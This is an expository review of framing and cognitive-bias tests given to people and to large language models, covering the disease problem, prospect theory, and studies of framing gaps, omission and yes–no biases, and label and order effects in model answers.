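# Framing and Cognitive-Bias Scenarios as Tests of How Robustly Language Models Decide

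## Framing tests: the human experiments and how they are put to language models

A framing test presents the same decision in two or more wordings and checks whether the answer changes. Psychologists have used such tests on people since the early 1980s. Researchers now give them to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because people ask these models for advice and let them make choices. Advice that depends on how a question happens to be worded is hard to rely on. The test is usually a short invented story about an outbreak, a flood or a patient with two possible treatments. A frame is one of several ways of describing the same options or outcomes. A framing effect is a change in decision that the frame causes while the described facts stay the same.

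### The disease problem

Most of this work goes back to a scenario in Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). University students were asked to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes to combat it. One group read the programmes' outcomes described as lives saved, and a separate group read them described as deaths.

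| Frame | Sure option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Gain (152 people) | 200 people will be saved: 72% chose it | 1/3 probability that all 600 are saved, 2/3 that nobody is: 28% |
| Loss (155 people) | 400 people will die: 22% chose it | 1/3 probability that nobody dies, 2/3 that all 600 do: 78% |

If 200 of the 600 live, 400 die, so the two sure options are the same programme. The two gambles are also the same, since each offers a one in three chance that everyone lives and a two in three chance that everyone dies. The expected number of survivors is 200 for both the sure option and the gamble (1/3 × 600 + 2/3 × 0 = 200), though the test doesn't depend on this equality. A person may reasonably prefer either the sure programme or the gamble, but it is inconsistent to choose the sure programme when the outcomes are described as survivors and the gamble when they are described as deaths.

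Each student saw only one version, so the experiment did not observe anyone switching choices. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of people like these students (72% minus 22%) would take the sure programme in the gain frame and refuse it in the loss frame. Tversky and Kahneman called the two problems "effectively identical", though *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* traces part of the effect to differences in what the descriptions include.

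Framing tests examine description invariance, the principle that equivalent descriptions of a choice should lead to the same decision. Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, listed it with three other assumptions behind the standard theory of rational choice. They judged that every theorist accepted invariance, while some of the other assumptions had well-known critics. They counted two descriptions as equivalent if the decision maker, on reflection, would see them as descriptions of the same problem.

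The 1986 article also describes an earlier study in which people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. In one version, 90 of 100 surgery patients survive the operation and its aftermath, while in the other, 10 of 100 die. No patients die during radiation treatment, but fewer are alive after five years than with surgery. When the outcomes were given as survival figures, 18% of respondents preferred radiation, compared with 44% when they were given as mortality figures. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than among clinic patients.

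Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is prospect theory, their account of how people actually choose under risk. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further unit matters less than the one before. A square root can approximate this effect. When the options are described as lives saved, the reference point is everyone dead, so the outcomes count as gains. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth √200, or about 14, while a one-in-three chance of saving 600 is worth a third of √600, or about 8, so people tend to prefer the sure option. When the options are described as deaths, the reference point is everyone alive, so the outcomes count as losses. A certain 400 deaths is then worth −20, while a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths is worth about −16, so people tend to prefer the gamble. The full theory also replaces the stated probabilities with decision weights,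 which strengthens the pattern here.

The effect has been replicated, but at a smaller size than in 1981. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), Klein, Ratliff and colleagues repeated the problem in 36 samples with 6,271 people. They found a Cohen's d (the difference between two groups in standard deviations) of 0.60, compared with 1.13 in the original. The effect was statistically significant in the expected direction in 86% of the samples and in the opposite direction in none. It varied little between online and laboratory samples, or between the United States and other countries. Percentages are easier to compare with results from models. Across more than forty studies of disease-type problems, an average of 63% of people chose the sure gain and 41% the sure loss, a difference of 22 points.

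Rachev, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*, put the question to 88,181 people in 47 countries during a real outbreak. The effect was somewhat larger, at 0.69, so the odds of choosing the sure option were about three and a half times as high in the gain frame as in the loss frame. The effect was smaller among people who recognised the problem. This matters for testing language models, because their training text may well include such a famous problem.

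### Kinds of framing, and the biases that travel with it

The disease problem is one kind of framing among several, and results for one kind need not carry over to another. Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998), in *All Frames Are Not Created Equal*, argued that the literature looked contradictory because researchers were using one word for three things:

- Risky-choice framing changes willingness to take a risk, as in the disease problem.
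- Attribute framing changes how people rate a single feature. Levin and Gaeth, in *How Consumers are Affected by the Framing of Attribute Information*, found that consumers rated ground beef more favourably under the label "75% lean" than under "25% fat", and that the difference shrank once they had tasted the meat.
- Goal framing changes how persuasive a message is, as when a vaccination leaflet stresses either the benefit of having the injection or the cost of going without it.

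Many of the stories researchers give to models are moral dilemmas, where the human framing effect is less certain. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, a meta-analysis of 146 experiments with 49,564 participants, reports an average effect of 0.50 when different people see different versions. Correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, reduces the average to 0.22. A study that compares a model with the human effect in a moral dilemma therefore has a much weaker benchmark than one that uses the disease problem.

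Scenario tests often include four related biases, each tested by changing one feature and keeping the facts the same. Anchoring is the tendency for a number that a person has just seen to pull a later estimate toward it. Klein and colleagues, for example, gave participants a figure that was clearly too high or too low before asking them to estimate the population of Chicago. Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal or greater harm caused by doing nothing, so a test might have the same patient die of a vaccine in one version and of the disease in the other. Status quo bias is a preference for whatever the story describes as the current arrangement. A tester can describe plan X as current policy in one version and plan Y in the other, with switching costs kept at zero. An order effect is a change in decision caused by which option comes first.

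Order effects are a bias worth studying in its own right, and they also complicate every other test, because any two options have to appear in some order.

### What kind of test subject a language model is

A language model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word or a single letter. It scores every candidate for the next token. The software converts these scores into probabilities and, in ordinary use, draws a token at random according to them. The same prompt can therefore produce "A" on one run and "B" on the next. Researchers call the frequency of such differences repeat disagreement.

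Temperature is the setting that controls how much the answers vary. The software divides each token's score z by the temperature T before converting the scores to probabilities, so a token's probability is proportional to exp(z/T). If a model that must reply A or B gives A a probability of 73% at temperature 1, that probability rises to 88% at temperature 0.5 and falls to 62% at temperature 2. Near temperature zero, the model almost always replies A.

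Sampling temperature can magnify or hide a framing effect, so readers need to know the temperature to interpret a reported effect. Suppose a model chooses the sure option with a probability of 55% in the gain frame and 45% in the loss frame at temperature 1. Over many runs, the difference is about 10 points. Near temperature zero, it grows to about 100 points because the model almost always chooses the more likely option in each frame. If the probabilities are instead 95% and 55%, the 40-point difference at temperature 1 disappears near zero because the sure option is more likely in both frames.

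Psychologists usually give each person only one version, because someone who has just answered the gain version may notice that the loss version describes the same choice. With a language model, a researcher can test both versions on the same subject by opening a new conversation for every run, so that the model has no memory of the others. But thirty runs of one model are closer to one person answering thirty times, with their memory wiped in between, than to thirty people answering once, so they measure how consistently that model answers that prompt.

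Models also differ in how they reach an answer. Conversational models answer directly, while reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length first. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 models on choices between gambles and found that the two groups behaved differently, with framing effects concentrated in the conversational models. Some products can work in either way. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, switched off the thinking step in Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash so that all six of their models would answer directly. Their results for Gemini may not apply when thinking is switched on.

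### One test from start to finish

Every test begins with a base scenario, the decision story from which the researcher makes all the versions. For example, a flood has reached an archive with 90 boxes of records, and the staff can choose between two rescue plans. One plan rescues exactly a third of the boxes. The other has a one-in-three chance of rescuing all of them and otherwise rescues none.

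The researcher writes matched versions of this scenario that differ only in the feature under test. In the gain version, the careful plan means that "30 boxes will be saved", and the bold plan offers a one-in-three chance of saving all 90 and a two-in-three chance of saving none. In the loss version, the careful plan means that "60 boxes will be ruined", and the bold plan offers a one-in-three chance that none will be ruined and a two-in-three chance that all 90 will. The flood, the staff, the numbers at stake and the closing question are worded identically in both versions.

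The order of the options can also create a false framing effect. Suppose a model ignores the frame but picks the first plan 70% of the time. If the careful plan comes first in the gain version and second in the loss version, the model will choose it in 70% of gain runs and 30% of loss runs. The researcher will then report a 40-point framing effect that does not exist. Counterbalancing prevents this by presenting every option equally often in each position and under each label. With two frames, two orders and two ways of assigning the letters A and B, the archive story yields eight prompts. Chandramouli and Gernand used a simpler method for the same purpose, randomising on every run whether the sure option was A or B.

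The researcher now runs each prompt, say, 25 times in fresh conversations at temperature 1, which gives 100 answers per frame. A model may name both plans or decline to choose, so the researcher needs a rule for such replies before the runs begin. Chandramouli and Gernand asked once more for a single letter, whereas Ge and colleagues marked such replies invalid and calculated percentages from the rest.

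Suppose the model chooses the careful plan in 81 of the 100 gain runs and 46 of the 100 loss runs. The framing gap is the percentage of runs in which the model chooses an option under one frame minus the percentage under the other, here 81 − 46 = 35 points. Researchers then test whether chance alone could produce a gap of that size. Some studies instead report a change rate, the share of matched versions on which the model's recorded answer differs. The average gap may be zero while the change rate is high if the loss frame pushes a model towards the gamble in half the stories and away from it in the other half.

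Two additions make the result easier to interpret. The first is a mirrored scenario, which presents the same topic in the opposite frame. Chandramouli and Gernand needed this because their original set described an outbreak and a reserve fund only as gains, and a storm and a wildfire only as losses. A model that was especially cautious about disease would therefore have seemed to respond to the frame. The second is a positive control, a version in which the facts do change. If the careful plan now rescues only 2 boxes out of 90 and the model still chooses it every time, its framing gap of zero reflects a fixed choice rather than consistency.

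When the test included mirrored versions and offered no further information, all six models that Chandramouli and Gernand tested chose the sure option less often in the loss frame than in the gain frame. The gap ranged from 27 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 79 for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, with 120 runs per frame for each model. All six gaps exceed the 22-point human average for disease-type problems, though the stories and procedures differ too much for a strict comparison.

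Researchers disagree about how to interpret such a gap, and more than one of their four views may be right about the same model. Some hold that models have taken on human biases, most obviously from the human writing in their training data. Others think the test itself produces much of the shift, through the order of the options, their labels or the model's recall of a famous problem. A third view is that newer models are largely free of the effect, at least when they reason at length or follow explicit rules for deciding. A fourth questions whether the shift is an error at all, because a speaker's choice of frame can carry information that may lead a sensible listener to decide differently.

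## The view that models have taken on human framing biases

The case for this view starts with training data. Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, most of which people wrote. This training rewards the model for matching what people write, whether or not they are consistent. Suppose writers tend to favour the certain option when a passage emphasises survivors, and the gamble when it emphasises deaths. A model that predicts such passages well has to give the certain option a higher probability after "saved" than after "die", even if no developer intended this.

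Human judgement also enters later, when developers turn the trained model into a chatbot through further training, called fine-tuning. In one common method, people compare answers and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. If those people like cautious answers more after one wording of a question than after another, the model can learn that preference too.

Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Road Rage Against the Machine*, argue that human language carries values, biases and moral judgements that models may learn. They report that people and models share a bias towards blaming driverless cars. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* makes a similar argument about biases in general, but denies that models have true cognition. This view can be right even if models don't dread losses, as long as their answers follow the human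 pattern.

If models have taken on human framing biases, their answers should shift in the same direction as people's, even in stories the models have never seen. Inconsistent answers alone are not enough to support the view, since an error-prone system would give them too. The six models that Chandramouli and Gernand tested did shift in the same direction as people, with all six choosing the sure option less often in the loss frame.

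### Early tests on Codex and GPT-3

Researchers began applying the psychology of bias to language models in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. In *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, Jones and Steinhardt (2022) studied Codex, OpenAI's code-completion model. They drew on the framing effect for the idea that irrelevant features of a question can sway an answer, and looked for a similar effect in code completion.

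The researchers gave Codex 164 programming problems, each with tests that show whether a solution works. Before each problem, they placed an unrelated function containing a useless line, such as an instruction to print "Hello world!". Codex solved 32.9% of the original problems, but only 2.4% to 10.6% with the extra function in front, depending on the useless line. On average, it copied that line into its answer 81% of the time, compared with 4.5% without the extra function.

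The effect is very large, but the test is quite different from the disease problem. Its two prompts do not describe the same choice, and a human programmer would be unlikely to solve a problem by copying the line above it. Jones and Steinhardt used human biases mainly to guess where models might fail, which works whether or not the models' failures have the same cause as the human ones. They also found that GPT-3, a general-purpose OpenAI model, changed its responses predictably with the framing of a question.

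Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, gave GPT-3 twelve short problems from psychology experiments to test whether it answers as people do. It answered six correctly, and its six mistakes were all ones that people commonly make. One problem describes Linda as outspoken, bright and politically active, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also an active feminist. GPT-3 chose the second, as people tend to, although it cannot be more likely because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

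Small edits then spoiled the resemblance:

- In a problem about a taxi accident, 85% of the city's cabs are green and 15% are blue. Asked how likely it was that the cab in the accident was black, GPT-3 replied 20%.
- In a logic puzzle with four cards, GPT-3 correctly chose to turn over A and 7 when the cards appeared in the order A, K, 4, 7. When the order was 4, 7, A, K, it chose A and K.
- A well-known puzzle gives the total price of a bat and a ball and states that the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. GPT-3 gave the usual wrong answer, that the ball costs 10 cents. It gave the same answer after an edit that made the bat cost $1.00 more than the bat, which is nonsense.

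Binz and Schulz ran the model at temperature 0, so random sampling does not explain these changes. They suspected that GPT-3's training text had included the famous problems or close variants of them. A person who answers "10 cents" has subtracted too hastily, but a model that gives the same answer to a meaningless question may be completing a familiar passage.

They also repeated Kahneman and Tversky's original analysis of choices between gambles, using GPT-3's answer probabilities in place of people's choices. GPT-3 showed three of the six biases in that analysis. It showed a framing effect, in which its preference changed depending on whether a choice was presented in terms of gains or losses. It also preferred guaranteed outcomes even when their expected value was slightly lower, and it tended to give the difference between chances of 1% and 2% more weight than the difference between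 41% and 42%. The gamble pairs are famous, so recall could have helped here too. A model that had absorbed all human risk preferences should also have shown the other three biases.

### Moral dilemmas and the pull towards "no"

Giving people and models the same scenarios helps show whether a bias is human. Cheung, Maier and Lieder did this in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), an earlier version of which was titled *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2024). Their first study compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with a representative US sample of 285 people on 22 dilemmas. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes nine of these as collective action problems, such as whether to save water in a drought. It describes the other 13 as moral dilemmas,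 such as whether to expose wrongdoing at work, in which weighing costs and benefits conflicts with following a moral rule.

In the collective action problems, the models were more altruistic than people. In the moral dilemmas, they showed a stronger omission bias than people did, usually endorsing inaction over action. The difference is clearest on questions about helping others. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time on average when it required doing nothing.

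A second study, with 474 people, replicated the omission bias and found another that the people did not share. Most of the models leaned towards answering "no", regardless of what "no" meant. For example, a model might answer "no" when asked whether to leave a meeting to help a roommate, and also when asked whether to stay in the meeting, which gives opposite advice about the same situation. A third study, with 491 people, found both biases in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. In that study, according to 404 Media, the difference between the two wordings averaged 4.6 percentage points in people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points in the four models.

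Omission bias is easy to confuse with a bias toward answering "no". In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested models for omission bias with 218 pairs of questions. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which is lying in the road in pain, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend will do so only if the driver says to, and the model is asked whether the driver should. In the second, the friend will do so unless the driver objects, and the model is asked whether the driver should object. Answering "no" both times leaves the deer alive in the first version and dead in the second, so the answers don't show a consistent opinion about what should happen to the deer. Lee and colleagues count such pairs of answers as omission bias. But "no" stands for inaction in both versions, so a model that merely favoured the word "no" would get the same score.

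The eight models gave this double "no" in 6% to 55% of the pairs. Larger models did so less often than smaller ones from the same family. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, for example, did so in 11% of pairs, and the 8-billion-parameter version in 49%. Lee and colleagues kept only dilemmas on which a model gave differing answers when it played five different moral philosophers. The average rate was about 30% in these dilemmas and about 12% in the ones they left out, so the higher figure describes hard cases rather than moral questions in general.

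Cheung and colleagues' fourth study is hard to reconcile with the simplest form of the view, which is that models' biases come straight from human writing. The study compared three versions of Llama 3.1: one with only the initial training on text, one fine-tuned as a chatbot, and Centaur, which was fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Dolan reports that the chatbot version showed strong omission and yes–no biases, while the other two did not. If these biases came straight from human writing, the text-only version should have had them too.

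A supporter of the view can answer that fine-tuning depends on human judgement too. Maier told Dolan that the biases arose from attempts to train what the company and its users considered good behaviour. But that is different from copying a human bias, because people who reward cautious, inoffensive answers may produce a model that answers "no" too readily even if they don't have that habit themselves. The comparison also covers only one family of models, and it concerns inaction and the word "no" rather than gains and losses, so it does not show where a gain–loss framing effect comes from.

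The pull towards "no" also varies between models. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) gave ten more recent models twenty moral dilemmas, varying the question, the order of the answers and their labels. On a scale where 1 is the strongest possible pull, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its thinking switched off had a pull of 0.91 towards "no" when "yes" appeared first. Of this, 0.70 came from the word and 0.21 from its position. The model's leaning disappeared once neutral labels replaced "yes" and "no", so it showed no clear tendency to reject what the question proposed. GPT-5.6-Luna, at its lowest reasoning setting, had almost no pull towards either word but a pull of 0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed. If every model had inherited the bias from much the same body of human writing, it ought to look more alike across models.

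### Eight biases in 45 models

*The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest of these surveys. Working with psychologists, the researchers wrote 220 story templates for eight biases, including anchoring and framing. Software filled each template with 25 sets of names and numbers, and the researchers presented every story at five levels of detail, for a total of 27,500 prompts. They collected more than 2.8 million answers from 45 models. Because most of the stories were new combinations, these models are less likely than GPT-3 to have been recalling a famous problem.

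Knipper and colleagues counted how often each model gave the answer a bias would lead to. Averaged over all eight biases, the rate ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for the smallest version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The rates for framing alone varied much more: 6% for o4-mini, 19% for GPT-4.1, 68% for Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 87% for another small Qwen model.

Within the Qwen2.5 family, the average rate fell from 57% at 0.5 billion parameters to 31% at 32 billion, and was still 31% at 72 billion. This trend suggests that imitation does not fully explain the bias. Larger models are generally better at predicting human text, so if the bias were simply part of what they had learned to predict, they should show it at least as strongly as smaller models do.

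More detailed prompts reduced most biases. The rate for framing fell from 53% with the least detailed prompts to 44% at the third level of detail, which breaks the question into explicit steps. The rate for availability bias, the habit of judging an event likely because an example comes easily to mind, fell from 28% to 13%. But the rate for overattribution, the habit of explaining behaviour by someone's character rather than their circumstances, rose from 33% to 48%. Knipper and colleagues suggest that the added detail drew attention to the part of the story that leads to the mistake.

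These rates need careful reading because answers counted as biased can have other causes. In the paper's example of framing, the choice is between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and one with an 83% success rate. The first is better, since 11% mortality means 89% survival, and choosing the second counts as biased. The question therefore tests whether a model can convert one figure into the other, and a model that guessed would appear biased half the time. Guessing may explain some of the high rates among the smallest models. In another example, a player can take 100 coins for certain or accept a gamble worth 150 on average (80% × 200 − 20% × 50). The study counts taking the certain coins as a bias, though a cautious player could reasonably prefer them.

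### The same odds in high-stakes advice

A true framing test has to keep the options the same and change only their description. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale, using 240 scenarios with the kinds of questions people bring to a chatbot. The scenarios were divided equally among healthcare, finance, education and careers, and legal or consumer disputes. GPT-5 drafted the candidates, the researchers selected and refined them, and two reviewers checked that the gain and loss versions of each scenario posed the same decision.

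In one scenario, someone with $20,000 in savings is thinking of investing $8,000 in a friend's startup. The gain version gives a 60% chance that the investment will lead to a positive financial outcome, and the loss version gives a 40% chance that it will not. A third, neutral version states that the estimated probability of a positive outcome is 60%. Each scenario appeared with success probabilities of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. Across all scenarios, the three frames and four probabilities produced 2,880 prompts, which the researchers gave to seven models at temperature 0. They sent each prompt separately, so no model saw two versions together. The models had to recommend "yes", "no" or "uncertain" and rate the risk of the action, among other things, from 1 to 5.

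The main comparison is between the gain and loss versions, because the neutral version, like the gain version, mentions only the favourable outcome. Zhang and colleagues grouped the three answers that a model gave to the same scenario at the same probability, and obtained 6,644 complete groups. The recommendation differed between gain and loss in 2,153 groups (32.4%), but it reversed between "yes" and "no" in only 42 (0.63%).

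Nearly all the changes (98.1%) were moves into or out of "uncertain". In 1,301 groups, the model was uncertain in the gain frame and advised against the action in the loss frame. In another 681, it recommended the action in the gain frame and became uncertain in the loss frame. In the other 129 groups with such a move, the loss frame made the advice more favourable. Typically, the advice moved one step towards caution when the prompt mentioned failure.

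A shift of a single step can still matter to the person asking. Someone told that a settlement offer is a close call may look into it further, but may turn it down if told "no". Counting only outright reversals would have missed almost all of these shifts, and allowing only "yes" and "no" would have forced every uncertain answer to one side. The 32.4% therefore cannot be compared directly with the framing gaps of Chandramouli and Gernand, whose models had to pick one of two options.

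Loss wording made models less willing to recommend an uncertain action in the study by Zhang and colleagues, whereas it makes people more willing to gamble in the disease problem. These results do not conflict, because the disease problem sets a sure option against a gamble, while the study's prompts describe the success rate of one proposed action. That is closer to attribute framing, as with beef labelled lean or fat, and the models shifted in the same direction as people do in such tests. But no people answered the study's prompts, so it cannot show whether they would have shifted as often. The loss sentence also contains a "not" that the gain sentence lacks, and difficulty with negation could account for part of the shift.

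The frame changed the models' risk ratings as well as their recommendations. All seven models rated the same action riskier in the loss frame, by 0.285 points on average. The difference was largest (0.535 points) when the chance of success was 20% and smallest (0.109) when it was 80%. One plausible reason is that the loss version of a 20% chance puts a large number, 80%, next to the bad outcome. Three human raters, who did not know which frame had produced which answer, also judged that answers to the loss versions made the action seem riskier. They found those answers more directive too, as one would expect if the models had often switched from "uncertain" to "no".

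All seven models were susceptible, though far from equally:

| Model | Recommendation changed | Reversed between yes and no |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% | 1.98% |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 1.47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.21% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% | 0.21% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 0.11% |

GPT-4o-mini, the oldest of the three OpenAI models, raises the overall figure. The other six models average about 27%, which is still more than one recommendation in four. GPT-5 did slightly worse than the older and smaller GPT-4.1-mini, so OpenAI's newer models were not always steadier.

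The stiff wording of the prompts might have caused the changes, or the models might have changed their answers anyway on a second run. To address both possibilities, Zhang and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with 32 scenarios on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They rewrote each scenario by hand in a conversational style, keeping the facts and numbers, and ran every prompt three times.

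Rewriting the scenarios in conversational wording made little difference overall. The recommendation changed between frames in 36.8% of pairs with the original wording and 34.2% with the conversational wording, a difference that could be due to chance. Models varied considerably, though. With conversational wording, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its recommendation in 14.1% of pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 32.0% and GPT-4o-mini in 56.5%. In the main test, Gemini had changed more often than Claude. The smaller set of scenarios may explain this reversal, but it is still a reason not to rank models on one set of prompts.

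The researchers compared the three answers to each identical prompt and found that they differed in 7.1% of comparisons, even at temperature 0. They then compared each of the three answers to the gain framing with each of the three answers to the loss framing, giving nine comparisons for every scenario, probability and model, and 34.3% of these differed. Ordinary variation between runs therefore accounts for only a small part of the effect. The disagreement rate fell to 6.7% when a single sentence stated the chances of both success and failure.

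This study offers the best support so far for the view that models have taken on human biases about gain–loss wording. Its scenarios were not classic puzzles, the gain and loss versions described the same odds, and the recommendations shifted in a direction also seen in human experiments.

### How human the errors are

Whether a model's errors are "human-like" depends on which errors it makes as well as how many. *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2024) tested seven models on tasks from the psychology of reasoning. The models often failed, as people do, but their wrong answers were often not the ones that human biases produce, and a model's responses to the same task could be significantly inconsistent. In Binz and Schulz's earlier test of GPT-3, every error on the twelve original problems was a typical human one, but its answers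 to the edited versions were just as unlike human ones as those of the seven models.

These results count against any general claim that models reason as people do, but they bear less directly on framing. The tasks in such batteries usually have a correct answer, so a researcher can check whether a wrong answer is the usual human mistake or something else, such as an arithmetic error. In a framing test, neither option is wrong by itself, so the researcher has to compare how models' and people's answers change between versions, including the direction and size of the change and which stories produce it.

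The view predicts the direction of models' biases well, but these biases are often stronger than people's. All the framing gaps that Chandramouli and Gernand measured exceeded the human average for disease-type problems, and the preference for inaction in Cheung and colleagues' dilemmas was far stronger in models than in people. This seems odd at first, since biases taken on from people should be about as strong as they are in people.

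Sampling could explain some of the excess. Suppose a model had learned the average human percentages for disease-type problems, and gave the sure option a probability of 63% in the gain frame and 41% in the loss frame. At temperature 1, its framing gap would match the human gap of 22 points. Near temperature zero, the gap would approach 100 points, because the model would almost always give the more common human answer in each frame. This doesn't happen in a group of people, because those in the minority still give their own answers. An exaggerated gap is therefore compatible with a bias inherited from people. Studies that compare models with people need to report answer probabilities, or at least the temperature.

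The same argument does not explain the bias towards "no", because lowering the temperature only exaggerates an existing leaning, and the people in Cheung and colleagues' studies had no such leaning for models to learn. "Human-like" is therefore the wrong description of that bias, even if human raters helped to cause it, though it remains plausible for gain–loss framing. A stricter test would give people and models the same stories and check whether the ones that sway people most also sway the models most. This requires human answers to the same items, which Ge and colleagues had for their gambles.

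## The view that the shifts come from the test, not the model

Comparing models with people only makes sense if the recorded answers reflect the choice in the story, and some researchers doubt that they do. They argue that many recorded answers depend on how the options are listed (order effects), what they are called, such as "Case 1" or "(A)" (label effects), and how the test turns a reply into a score. If so, part of what looks like a model's bias is a fault in the experiment. A related worry is that a model may recall a famous problem.

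### Takemoto's self-driving-car dilemmas

The best-documented example starts with *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024). Takemoto generated 50,000 dilemmas about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed, modelled on a large online experiment with people. In one, the car can continue and kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing on a red signal (Case 1), or swerve into a concrete barrier and kill the man, woman and boy in the car (Case 2). The model had to choose which case was better.

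The dilemmas varied nine features, including the gender, age and number of those at risk, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether some were pets. For each feature, Takemoto calculated how much more often a model spared one kind of character than the other, averaged over the other features. A gender score of 0.4, for example, means women's chance of being spared was 40 percentage points higher than men's.

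Takemoto tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. Most of them favoured humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, as people do. Llama 2 also favoured passengers over pedestrians and, slightly, men over women. Some choices may have had little to do with the story. When Takemoto asked PaLM 2 why it had spared the less fit group, it often replied that fewer people would die, although the two groups were the same size.

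### Oh and Demberg's re-examination

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated the experiment with Llama 2 and obtained almost the same preferences. They then presented the same dilemmas in three other ways. In this table, X and Y stand for the two outcomes of a dilemma:

| Version | Listed first | Listed second |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Case 1: X | Case 2: Y |
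| Reversed-label | Case 2: X | Case 1: Y |
| Reversed-content | Case 1: Y | Case 2: X |
| (A)/(B) | (A): X | (B): Y |

A model that decides by content chooses the same outcome in every version. A model that always answers "Case 1" chooses X in the original and Y in both reversed versions. A model that always picks the option listed first chooses Y only in the reversed-content version. Comparing the versions can therefore separate a label effect from an order effect.

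When the labels were reversed, Llama 2 strongly preferred "Case 1" whatever that case contained. With the labels (A) and (B), it nearly always chose (B) or gave no valid answer, and almost all of its measured preferences reversed.

That last result puzzled Oh and Demberg because a model that nearly always answers "(B)" should show no preferences, yet the calculation produced strong ones. They found that Takemoto's program had distributed the features very unevenly between the two options. In dilemmas between men and women, for instance, the second option usually favoured the women.

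Consider a model that always picks the second option, whatever the story. The table applies Oh and Demberg's counts to such a model, first in Takemoto's data and then in a new set that they generated with the features evenly spread:

| | Takemoto's data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas between men and women | 8,375 | 8,212 |
| Model spares the women | 6,249 (75%) | 4,152 (51%) |
| Model spares the men | 2,126 (25%) | 4,060 (49%) |
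| Apparent preference for women | 49 points | 1 point |

The model appears to favour women strongly in the first column and hardly at all in the second, though its behaviour is the same in both. Counterbalancing removes this apparent difference. The problem was worse for passengers and pedestrians. All 24,831 dilemmas between them put the passengers under one label and the pedestrians under the other, so a model that always picked the second option would have appeared to have the strongest possible preference.

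Few models lean this heavily, and a weaker leaning distorts the scores less. With the original prompt, Llama 2 chose Case 1 in 53% of its valid answers. If that leaning were unrelated to content, it would have shifted the gender score by only about 3 points (a 6-point lean multiplied by 0.49). The uneven data therefore explain the strange (A)/(B) result much better than they explain Llama 2's original preferences.

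GPT-4 leaned further, choosing Case 2 in 59% of dilemmas in the balanced data and Case 1 in 33%, with no valid answer in the rest. The same leaning in Takemoto's data could have added about 14 points to its preference for women. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025) put that preference at about 40 points, and GPT-4's preference for humans over pets at more than 90. The uneven data could account for a good part of the preference for women but little of the preference for humans.

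The 2025 study tested 52 models with Takemoto's earlier prompts and method of generating scenarios. It found that open models with more than 10 billion parameters were closer to human preferences than smaller ones. If smaller models are more easily swayed by labels, some of that difference may have nothing to do with moral views.

### How stable the balanced results were

Oh and Demberg gave the balanced dilemmas to eight models. Two versions of OLMo, a small open model, chose Case 2 in 99% and 96% of dilemmas and showed almost no preference on many features. The larger models had preferences, but many of these differed substantially from the ones Takemoto had reported.

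The researchers then presented each dilemma to four open models in 16 ways, combining eight forms of the prompt with two sets of labels. Some changes were as small as ending an instruction with a question mark. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 gave the same answer in all 16 versions for 12.6% of dilemmas, and the other three models did so for 1.3% or fewer. This standard is very strict, because a model with a 90% chance of keeping its original answer in each of the other 15 versions, independently, would pass only about 21% of the time. The researchers also sampled answers at temperature 0.6, so some would have changed even if the prompt had stayed the same.

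Mistral-7B, another small model, changed its choice of outcome in 10% of dilemmas when the labels were reversed and in 78% when the content was reversed. This pattern fits a preference for a position better than a preference for a particular label, which is Oh and Demberg's explanation, because a model that preferred a label would have changed its choice in both versions. Llama 3.1 70B was less stable when the labels were reversed (37%) than when the content was (19%). The researchers suspect this is because models have rarely seen lists that start with the second label. Swapping the content and keeping the labels in their usual order is therefore the cleaner way to counterbalance.

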